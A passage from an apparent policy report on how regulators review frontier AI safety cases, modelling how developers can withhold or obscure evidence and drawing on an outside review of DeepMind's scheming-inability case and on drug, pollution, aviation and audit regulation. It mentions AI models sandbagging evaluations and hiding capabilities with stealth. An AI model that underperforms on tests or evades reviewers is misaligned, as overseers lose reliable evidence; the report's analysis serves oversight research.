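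Ali and colleagues assume that understanding takes the responder no effort and is outside her control, while the reviewer in the constructed example decides whether to spend resources on a check. They also assume that options benefit the responder on average. The trap therefore best describes a reviewer who would approve a typical model but doubts the one under review.

### Promises, menus and effort

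Either party in the cherry-picking model can gain from commitment. The table gives expected payoffs in the example with eight options.

| Arrangement | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer always offers a mutually beneficial option if there is one | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| An option drawn at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer gains about 55% just by giving up his choice. A developer could do something similar by publishing a long list of possible evaluations and letting the reviewer publicly draw lots to decide which ones the safety case will report. It could do better still by promising to offer only what benefits both sides, but that promise is harder to verify than a public draw, because a reviewer that cannot evaluate the proposal cannot tell whether it benefits both sides.

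Ali and colleagues find that the proposer's best binding policy may still include some harmful options, if they are rare enough for an uninformed responder to accept everything. Commitment benefits the proposer only when the responder understands too little to accept unseen proposals without it.

The responder can also commit to a policy, and her best one may refuse some options that would benefit her, so that the proposer looks for ones that benefit her more. But a demanding standard also gives the proposer more reason to propose a harmful option when she cannot judge it. To counter this, she has to refuse more often in those cases, and she may also settle for a target closer to what the proposer wants. In some examples, her commitment also benefits the proposer. It is especially valuable to her when the proposer has many options, because without it her payoff falls towards zero.

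Requiring several proposals instead of one may help. Suppose the responder can never evaluate proposals. When the proposer offers only one option, she accepts if there are at most three options in total. When he has to offer two and she picks one blindly, she accepts if there are up to six, because his second choice is less extreme than his first.

However, the menu requirement backfires when the menu contains only a small share of the available options. If there are eight options and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate them, requiring a menu of two lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. The proposer can include one mutually beneficial option for a responder who understands the menu and one harmful option for a responder who doesn't. When there are many options, an uninformed responder will accept only if the menu contains at least 37% of them.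 A reviewer that asks for two alternative release plans might therefore gain little if the developer chose them from a hundred, although a reviewer with the expertise to compare them would benefit.

Scrutiny also affects how hard the proposer looks for good options. The proposer works harder as the responder becomes better informed, because more of his proposals succeed, until the responder understands enough to accept unseen proposals. Past that level, more scrutiny makes him work less.

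A proposer who generates options faster may do worse. In a version of the model where options arrive over time, doubling the arrival rate from 3 to 6 reduces the proposer's payoff by 44% and the responder's by 35%. The proposer can wait for an option that favours him more, and the responder knows this. AI tools that generate safety arguments quickly could create the same problem, because a reviewer would have to wonder how many drafts came before the one it received.

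### Complexity as a choice

The constructed example fixes the detection probability d, but a developer can influence it. Suppose a file has 20 components, a withheld result leaves a trace in exactly one of them, and examining each component lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.025. Examining all 20 lowers the payoff by 0.5 and always finds the trace, as in the original example. If the developer pads the file to 50 components, a reviewer that still examines 20 at random has a 0.4 probability of finding the trace.

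To deter withholding, the reviewer has to examine 40% of components on average, either by reading 40% of the files in full or by reading 40% of every file. That comes to 8 components per file before the padding and 20 after, so the committed reviewer's payoff falls from 0.64 to 0.40. A reviewer with discretion stops checking altogether once files have more than 36 components.

Padding is less attractive if honest developers can keep their files short. A reviewer could then treat needless length the same way it treats silence, or check long files more heavily. But honest developers of complicated systems may need long files, and a reviewer may not be able to tell when the length is needless.

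In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) address a common complaint that certification produces excessive complexity, too little scrutiny and too many undeserved approvals. In their model, senders with good and bad products choose the same level of complexity, so the receiver cannot infer quality from complexity. If the receiver would refuse without further information, the sender simplifies. If she would otherwise approve, she becomes less selective as complexity increases, and under certain conditions the result is complexity inflation.

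In the constructed example, if all developers withhold bad results, a reviewer would refuse a model when fewer than 91% of models are safe and approve it when more are. Developers therefore have a reason to write clearly when the regulator puts the burden of proof on them, but to write at length when the reviewer is under pressure to approve, perhaps because earlier releases caused no visible harm.

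Complexity can be a good or a bad sign. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023) model a designer who chooses both a product's quality and how hard that quality is to assess. When the designer's interests are closer to those of the person who accepts or rejects the product, products become more complex but also better. But stronger demand or weaker competition between designers makes products more complex and worse. A market with a few developers and eager customers would fit the second case better, though the model was not built for safety reviews.

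Evidence on company reports is also mixed. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, observe that managers use complex descriptions sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform. They find that complexity does not simply rise or fall with a firm's performance. A rule against long reports would therefore penalise some informative ones.

In *Complex Disclosure*, a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report, which removed innocent explanations for complexity. They chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The statistical analysis suggests that receivers may not have realised why senders used complexity, or may have been too confident in their ability to process it.

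The subjects played a simple game, so the size of their mistakes is a poor guide to how specialist reviewers would perform. But the experiment shows that readers can be misinformed even when disclosures must be truthful.

Greater expertise among reviewers might not remove the problem. In *When competence hurts* (2017), what a receiver learns depends on the sender's effort, the complexity of the facts and the receiver's own competence. Because a confusing message may reflect difficult facts instead of bad news, the sender can be unclear without showing that the news is bad. A more competent receiver can end up with less information and a lower payoff than a slightly less competent one. Training reviewers could therefore help less than expected if developers respond by explaining less.

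Limited attention can sometimes lead senders to disclose more. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models a receiver who decides how much attention to give a report after seeing how informative it will be. When attention takes a small effort, the sender provides more information than it would if attention took none, because otherwise the receiver may not read the report at all. A developer has this incentive only if reviewers withhold approval when they haven't read the file.

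Competition can have a stronger effect on disclosure. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) describes doctors choosing between rival drugs, and cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. In the paper's model, a receiver who finds information hard to process studies only one of two senders. If that sender restricts what she can learn, she can study the other instead and choose just as well. Neither sender gains by holding back, so in equilibrium both may provide all the information she would want.

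The argument depends on the decision-maker having to choose one of two options. But a safety reviewer can approve both developers' models or neither, and learns much less about whether one developer's model is safe from studying the other's.

### An outside review of a real safety case

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of how much a careful reader can find without access to the developer's records. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can act on. DeepMind also claims, based on evaluations, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

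According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers worked from the published paper, DeepMind's safety framework and the document describing the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no other contact with DeepMind, so they could not ask for missing documents and spent part of their time reconstructing what those might have contained.

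They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety arguments. It separates claims, arguments and evidence, and asks reviewers to search for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn a conclusion. The work went as follows:

1. Each member read the case alone and recorded doubts, to avoid groupthink.
2. The team examined the scope of the case and the logic of every step.
3. It modelled the system and worked out routes by which the model could cause severe harm.
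4. It assessed the evidence, including the literature that DeepMind cited.
5. It wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

Many of the gaps were in the scope. The published claim covered any severe harm, although much of the paper discussed only harm through scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included tools, memory and other software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a research laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research.

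They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a faulty software deployment led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. A person or a model with the right access can cause great damage through one change that ordinary controls fail to stop.

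The reviewers judged that the evaluations moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. Support for the second claim was weaker partly because the paper did not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The tests also overlapped, so several similar results provided less evidence than their number suggested.

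The reviewers held the paper to the standard for a deployment decision, while acknowledging that it might not have supported one. Some of their objections concern the format of Assurance 2.0, which one reviewer helped create. A developer could fail to follow that format and still have a sound argument. The counterexamples and the undefined scope are more serious because they would matter in any format. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing enough to make criticism possible.

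Much of what the members found was visible on first reading. They could already see that the safety case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance saw more. Later work developed these doubts and supplied evidence for them. Some steps took a lot of work but added little. Two members weighed the evidence using formal confirmation theory and found the exercise instructive, but its outputs were not directly useful.

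None of this gives an estimate of d. The reviewers found weaknesses in what DeepMind had written, but they never saw the underlying records, so we can't tell what share of missing results a similar review would detect. Reviewers who spend four person-months on a safety case might be very good at exposing weak arguments and still have almost no chance of finding a test run that the developer left out.

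### How confidence shrinks as arguments grow

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong still has to decide how far to trust the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model would not help with cyberattacks. A small fragment of the argument had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader had to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

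A full safety case has many more components. If there are 50 and all of them have to hold, the same calculation requires 99.9% confidence in each. Few judgements about what a new model will do when strangers use it deserve that much confidence.

The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that separate lines of argument for the same claim could give more confidence. For example, two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound would give 96% confidence that at least one is. But if both rely on evaluations that the model could have sandbagged, they may fail together.

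Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence in a safety case, but thought that trying to do so improved the case. They tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not make them correct. They also recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

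The more useful result for a reviewer may be the order in which to examine the components. If six of the seven components are nearly certain and one is doubtful, a reviewer gains most from checking the doubtful one. A developer could say which parts it considers weakest, as the DeepMind reviewers recommend. They also advise reviewers to form their own view first, which guards against a developer pointing to a harmless weakness to distract from a dangerous one.

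### Old practice and new systems

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety cases use the established method properly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that much of the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but omits important parts of the practice. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue, after training, that tests found no dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft engine safe because it did not fail in tests, without examining the decisions that made failure unlikely.

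They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They propose basing the case on a systematic record of hazards and what the developer did about each one. They also object to proposals to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because the format was meant to let developers argue from their own circumstances.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the limits of the older methods, which suit systems with precise specifications, stable designs and known ways to fail. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and they often have no correct answer to judge its behaviour against. If a company builds on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice.

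One proposal combines reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence with software that helps developers build safety cases. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a validator to check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry would keep approved versions.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI needs new techniques, and Lee and colleagues want safety cases to change as the system does. They disagree mainly about how much of the older method still applies when nobody can specify the system in advance.

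The older practice's strongest advantage against withheld evidence is that it leaves records from before anyone knew the results. A developer that has logged hazards and planned tests throughout development cannot easily leave out a test at the end, because the plan shows that a result should exist. Templates also help the reviewer by putting the material in a familiar order, but they let the developer see which sections the reviewer expects it to fill in.

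A complete document may not show that its authors understand the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be evidence of understanding, because nobody could write one without it. AI-generated documents can now look coherent without that understanding, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time for scrutiny.

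One proposal is that the person who decides on a release should state what they do and do not understand about the safety argument. Assessors would then test whether that person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. In trials on two scenarios, researchers were able to devise such tests but had not yet tried them on decision-makers.

### Better detection or cheaper checks?

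Remedies for complexity can raise the detection probability d, lower the cost of a check c, or do both. As long as d is at least 0.4, the reviewer's payoff depends only on the ratio c/d, whether or not the reviewer commits. If d and c both start at 0.5, either doubling d or halving c raises the payoff from 0 to 0.38 for a reviewer with discretion and from 0.48 to 0.64 for a committed one.

Below d = 0.4, detection matters more. The table starts from d = 0.3.

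| Change | Payoff, discretion | Payoff, commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Halve the cost of a check | 0 | 0.37 |
| Double the detection probability | 0.07 | 0.53 |

A reviewer with discretion gains nothing here from checks that take less effort, even if they take none. At this level of detection, checking every clean file cannot deter developers from withholding evidence, so the reviewer has to refuse some clean files. A reviewer with discretion will do that only if approving clean files is worth no more to it than refusing them, which leaves it with a payoff of 0.

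The DeepMind reviewers' recommendations fall fairly clearly into these groups. Asking for a structured argument, a definition of the system and a list of the conditions under which the case would expire mainly lowers c, because reviewers no longer have to reconstruct them. Running the evaluations independently, inspecting logs and changing the prompts mainly raises d. This access may also raise c. If it doubles both d and c, their ratio stays the same, and the reviewer gains only if d started below 0.4.

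When material is confidential, the reviewers recommend that a developer say it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders under controlled access. This would raise d even for readers without access, because they could distinguish a document the developer is protecting from one that was never written. A dishonest developer could still stay silent about a document that nobody knows to ask for.

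Shorter files improve both numbers. In the padding example, cutting a file from 50 components to 20 raises the detection probability from 0.4 to 1 for the same effort. A page limit would be crude, because developers would choose what to cut. A better rule might limit the length of the argument but require complete supporting logs, which the reviewer could sample at random.

The least demanding remedy may be to refuse incomplete files before examining them. The DeepMind reviewers note that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time on it. Suppose a quick check for missing documents reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.05 and finds half of all withheld results. A reviewer with discretion would then run it on 80% of clean files, developers would withhold only 4% of their bad results, and the reviewer's payoff would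 be 0.72, almost twice what it gets when checks are perfect but each reduces its payoff by 0.5.

The calculation assumes that a withheld result leaves a visible gap. Once developers know the list of required documents, they can fill each gap with something plausible. If the quick check then found only one withheld result in ten, the reviewer would again get 0 with discretion, however little effort the check took.

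## What do experiments and older regulators show?

No regulator has tested the review described in the models by randomly assigning developers to fixed or discretionary checks. But researchers have tested parts of it. Laboratory games have shown how people interpret silence, and the regulation of medicines, pollution, aircraft and auditors provides evidence about selective reporting and the effects of inspection.

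### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling in a simple game. A sender learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the actual number.

The design is useful because it removes most of the usual reasons for withholding a number. Showing the number is free, the receiver knows that the sender has one, and nobody needs to verify it. If senders still withhold numbers, it is probably because receivers are not suspicious enough.

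Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They also asked players what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and were closely related to how much the senders withheld. Receivers' guesses were consistent with their own stated beliefs, but many believed that silent senders had better numbers than those senders really had, at least when receivers got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

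Suppose receivers guess 2.5 after silence. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and their average is 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high. Feedback after every round would let receivers correct the error step by step, as Bertomeu's investors do. Without feedback, receivers can keep making the same mistake and senders can keep benefiting from it.

The experiment supports the mechanism behind unraveling, because senders responded to the suspicion they expected. It does not support the prediction that suspicion will be strong enough from the start to cause unraveling. As in the same researchers' experiment on complex disclosure, the size of the players' errors is a poor guide to how large professional reviewers' errors would be. The game had no checks, so it cannot show whether committed scrutiny would have changed what senders disclosed.

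In the constructed example, a reviewer with discretion sees its payoff fall from 0.379 to 0.118 if it believes that developers withhold bad results half as often as they do. It is willing to check only when it believes that at least 5% of clean files hide something, so developers can withhold 42% of their bad results, instead of 21%, before it reacts. A reviewer bound to check 40% of clean files still gets 0.64, because developers respond to the checking rate, not the reviewer's opinion of them.

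The trusting reviewer could learn from its checks, because it would expect one in twenty to uncover a withheld result, but almost one in ten would. If its checks missed half of what developers withhold, however, only about one in twenty would uncover a result, as it expected, and it might see no reason to change its mind.

### The same drug trials in two places

The FDA receives the plan for each drug trial before it begins, and a company seeking approval must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. But doctors rely largely on medical journals, where a trial may never appear.

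*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sets of reports for four antidepressants, then set the results beside those of a 2008 study of twelve older drugs by Turner's group. A trial counted as negative here unless the FDA judged it clearly positive. The effect size is the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

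| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Year of approval | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size according to FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Journals published nearly all the positive trials in both groups as positive. Among the older drugs, the results of 23 of the 74 trials were never published, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Other negative trials were published with results that made them look positive. More than nine in ten of the published trials therefore seemed to favour the drug, although the FDA considered only about half of all the trials positive.

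Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and journals published only the positive ones. The published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files.

A reviewer who checks only that every trial is mentioned can miss selective reporting. Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a statistically significant benefit. The nonsignificant results for the individual trials began on the fifth page of the results section.

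The comparison supports the prediction that favourable selection is more common when the audience does not know which tests took place. In Dye's terms, the FDA knew that the evidence existed because it had seen the plans, while doctors usually did not know. In Turner and colleagues' list of newer trials, some negative trials had a number in a public registry that outsiders could search, and others had none.

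| Negative trials of newer drugs | Reported as negative | In the misleading joint article | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The theory predicts this contrast, but registration may not have caused it. From 2005, leading journals required registration for publication, so companies that planned to publish had more reason to register. A company that expected to keep its results private could skip registration. Registration also did not prevent the misleading joint article.

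The general improvement is hard to explain for similar reasons. A 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post basic results. Turner and colleagues think such policies probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity also pushed companies towards openness. The newer group contains only four drugs, and all the trials of the two most recent were published transparently, so much of the improvement may reflect the habits of a few companies.

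The size of the remaining bias is also uncertain. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the newer drugs had an effect size of 0.33 in both places. But the FDA approves doses partly because they succeeded in trials, so this restriction excludes many of the disappointing results that companies had a reason to hide.

Fines seem to have had little direct effect. By the time of the study, companies had accrued more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, none of which the government had collected. Some of the pressure may have come from the registry, where outsiders could see that a result was overdue without waiting for an inspection.

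None of this measures what checking adds. Companies had to submit the negative trials to the FDA, so its files are not evidence of voluntary disclosure. Some trials may also have gone unpublished because journal editors preferred positive results, not because companies withheld them. And the comparison covers whether the drugs worked, not their side effects. Side effects are closer to a safety reviewer's concerns, and companies may report them more or less openly than benefits.

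### Lighter inspections for firms that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, launched in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives fines for firms that find a violation through their own monitoring, disclose it promptly and correct it. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

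The EPA said that it would continue to inspect these facilities at times of its choosing, and it did not promise fewer inspections. Inspectors disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself, while another said that a firm with one mistake was probably making others.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It compared how often inspectors visited each facility before and after it disclosed a violation, with non-disclosing facilities as a comparison group. It also counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. Regular internal audits should prevent some of these accidents by finding worn equipment and poor maintenance.

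On average, facilities that reported themselves had fewer inspections and fewer abnormal releases afterwards. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities with clean past records, and those with worse records showed no clear drop in either. Toffel and Short (2011) conclude in the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that regulators shifted resources away from firms that reported themselves, and that these firms' compliance and environmental performance improved enough to suggest they deserved the reduced scrutiny.

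This supports the prediction that a regulator with discretion will reduce scrutiny when a firm seems trustworthy. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found similar evidence in another EPA programme, 33/50, in which firms volunteered to cut pollution. Participants received lighter scrutiny, and the prospect of this encouraged firms to take part.

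It is harder to tell whether reporting a violation made firms behave better. Facilities chose whether to disclose, and a new manager might have both cleaned up a plant and reported its past violations. Comparing each facility with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as industry or location, but not of a change in management. The 2007 draft measured compliance by violations, and inspectors who visit less often may find fewer of them even if nothing has improved. Using abnormal releases instead avoids that problem, but facilities report those figures themselves.

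The content of the disclosures is another reason for caution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, more likely to concern reporting and less likely to concern emissions. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm, which would explain some of the difference, but firms may also have admitted small problems while staying silent about larger ones.

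Admitting a minor problem could even help a developer conceal a serious one. Suppose a developer in the constructed example has a minor bad result, which would not prevent approval, and a serious one. The reviewer checks 40% of files but only 20% for developers that admit something minor. Without the admission, withholding the serious result is worth 0.2, the same as disclosing it. With the admission, withholding is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, minus whatever the developer loses by making the admission. If that loss is below 0.4, the lighter checks give the developer an incentive to hide the serious result.

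Toffel and Short argue that a voluntary gesture signals a good firm only if bad firms find it too burdensome to imitate. They consider the Audit Policy more demanding than most voluntary programmes because firms have to admit violations. They also note that most earlier studies of industry self-regulation found little connection between joining a programme and measurable improvement.

Firms also seem to disclose more when they fear inspection. In earlier work that Toffel and Short describe, facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. Lighter inspections could therefore weaken one reason for reporting, although inspectors may have chosen facilities that had more to report.

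Inspections may also have direct benefits. The United States carries out about 20,000 Clean Air Act inspections of manufacturing plants a year, and Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. If inspectors tend to visit after unusually dirty years, some of that drop might have happened anyway. But if the effect is real, emissions stay higher when the EPA skips an inspection, even if the firm is honest. In the constructed example, checking an honest developer's file only helps by deterring others.

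The EPA deals with the same plants year after year, so it can use their records to decide which ones to trust. An AI developer also builds up a record, but a new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked, so good behaviour with an earlier model is weaker evidence than ten clean years at the same factory. The EPA can also fine a plant and make it fix a leak while it keeps operating, but a developer cannot take back a model's full parameters once it has released them for download.

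### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is closer to a safety case, because a regulator has to judge a complex technical argument before the product enters service. The FAA authorises employees paid by the manufacturer to do much of this scrutiny on the agency's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the certification, and its final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which MCAS activated unexpectedly. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result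 with the FAA.

Boeing's omission was withholding as the models define it, but it also affected how closely the FAA examined MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. Boeing later made the software more powerful. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect the changes.

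In the constructed example, a reviewer with discretion knows the stakes and chooses its checks accordingly. But the FAA got its information about the stakes largely from Boeing. A developer that makes a component seem routine can therefore make a check less likely, as well as hide what the check might have found.

Delegation in Boeing's case differed from the kind that Melumad and Mookherjee proposed, in which the inspector is more willing to check than the government is. Boeing's authorised employees had a potentially high chance of detecting problems because of their expertise and access to internal records, but their employer wanted approval. The House committee described cases in which they had failed to pass known concerns to the FAA.

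Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. It gives the FAA a say in which individuals may act on its behalf, and it restricts the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed them. This restriction most resembles committed scrutiny, because the FAA has to review those features even if the manufacturer's account is reassuring. The law still largely lets the agency decide how deeply to review them.

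The case shows how discretion and delegation can fail together, but not how often they do. Many aircraft passed through the same system and flew safely. The case also does not show that fixed inspections would have caught the problem. If a lottery had selected the MCAS file for a full check, inspectors who examined only the documents Boeing submitted might still have missed the problem.

The penalties came late, in January 2021, when Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $244 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families. Investigators found the omission because two crashes prompted them to go through Boeing's records. Investigators of an AI accident might find it harder to connect the damage to a particular model, or to a test that its developer left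 out years earlier.

### Inspecting the auditors

US audit regulation is the closest large test of inspections fixed in advance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to carry out annual inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and to inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. The choice of which audits to review is only partly fixed in advance, because the PCAOB selects some at random and uses judgement to pick others that look risky.

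Researchers have used differences in when and where inspections began to study their effects. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) did this with American auditors, where inspections began in stages. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted audited accounts more. That trust may have risen partly because investors knew that inspections existed, so the result does not directly measure how many errors auditors prevented.

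A study by Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) measures auditors' own behaviour more directly. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, than auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. This fits the prediction that the prospect of inspection makes the inspected party work harder or report more bad news. But countries that admitted the inspectors may also have differed from the others in ways that affected audits.

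These findings do not show that committed inspection is better than informed judgement. Some of the auditors whom inspectors could not reach lacked good peer review, so the comparison is partly between inspection and weaker oversight. According to *Audit the Auditors*, research suggests that both peer review and PCAOB inspection can improve audits, but the evidence on which works better is mixed. The change in 2002 also replaced reviewers from within the profession with a public body that could impose sanctions, so any improvement might come from the inspectors' independence or the sanctions rather than from committing to inspections in advance.

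To isolate the effect of commitment, researchers would need to compare two groups of auditors who faced the same inspectors, penalties and average amount of checking, with only one group's inspections fixed in advance. The reform changed all of these features together, so it doesn't provide that comparison. The prospect of inspection appears to affect what auditors do, but the theoretical value of commitment remains largely untested here.

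Audit inspectors can also compare a report with accounting standards, which specify much of what an auditor should do. Companies sometimes correct their accounts later, which shows that an earlier audit missed something. AI reviewers have fewer settled standards, and a developer and a reviewer may disagree about whether a test result is adverse.

### How many reviews would it take to find out?

Environmental and audit researchers can draw on thousands of facilities or company reports. A reviewer of frontier AI might see only a few dozen models in several years, and with so few cases it is hard to tell a good policy from a bad one.

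Suppose a reviewer in the constructed example receives 20 models a year and has full discretion. Developers withhold 21% of their bad results, and the reviewer finds 17 withheld results per 1,000 models, or about one every three years. The chance that it finds none in five years is 18%. If it finds none, its record of checks would look the same as that of a committed reviewer facing developers who disclose everything.

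To have a 95% chance of finding at least one withheld result, the reviewer would need about 176 models, which would take almost nine years. With a detection probability of 0.6, developers withhold 36% of their bad results, and the reviewer checks more files, so it still catches 40% of what they withhold. It would then need about 102 models, or five years. Over either period, the models, the tests and the developers' incentives would probably change.

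Accidents might not settle the question any sooner. The reviewer with perfect checks approves an unsafe model about once every two years, but that model may cause no visible harm for a long time. A reviewer could learn faster by planting known omissions in practice files, the same method it would use to measure its detection probability. It could also randomly vary its announced checking rate across types of submission and compare how many bad results developers disclose. With 20 models a year, though, even that experiment would take many years.

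## How far are today's reviews of frontier AI bound in advance?

At the start of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States required government approval before a developer released a frontier AI model. The reviewer in the constructed example can refuse a model, but most of today's reviewers can only ask questions, report what they find or seek a fine. A developer with a bad result usually decides for itself whether to delay the release.

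Several arrangements still expose developers to outside checks. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with it. The US government tests models if their developers agree, and six companies have signed a White House accord on audits. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. Some developers have begun to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

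| Arrangement | Who chooses the evidence? | Who sets the depth of checking? | Is the depth fixed beforehand? | What does withholding cost? | Must the reviewer report what it did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, under set headings; the Commission can demand more | The Commission, and outside evaluators for some tests | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not for each model |
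| US government testing | Developer offers the model; government runs its own tests | Government | Unclear, because the framework is secret | No stated penalty | To developers, "as appropriate" |
| White House accord | Company | Company and its auditor | No | No penalty | To a committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer; the auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs | Auditor | Frequency yes, depth no | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Yes, in a signed report |
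| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | State officials, if they investigate | No | Up to $1 million per violation; New York allows $3 million for repeats | No audit required |
| California SB 813 | Developer that volunteers for an assessment | Assessor, under rules from a state agency | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Embedded assessments | Evaluator, within the access it receives | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

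### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting those duties. A developer that signs the chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and their results.

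The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This makes it harder to present an unusual answer as typical, but it doesn't help the AI Office find an evaluation the developer left out.

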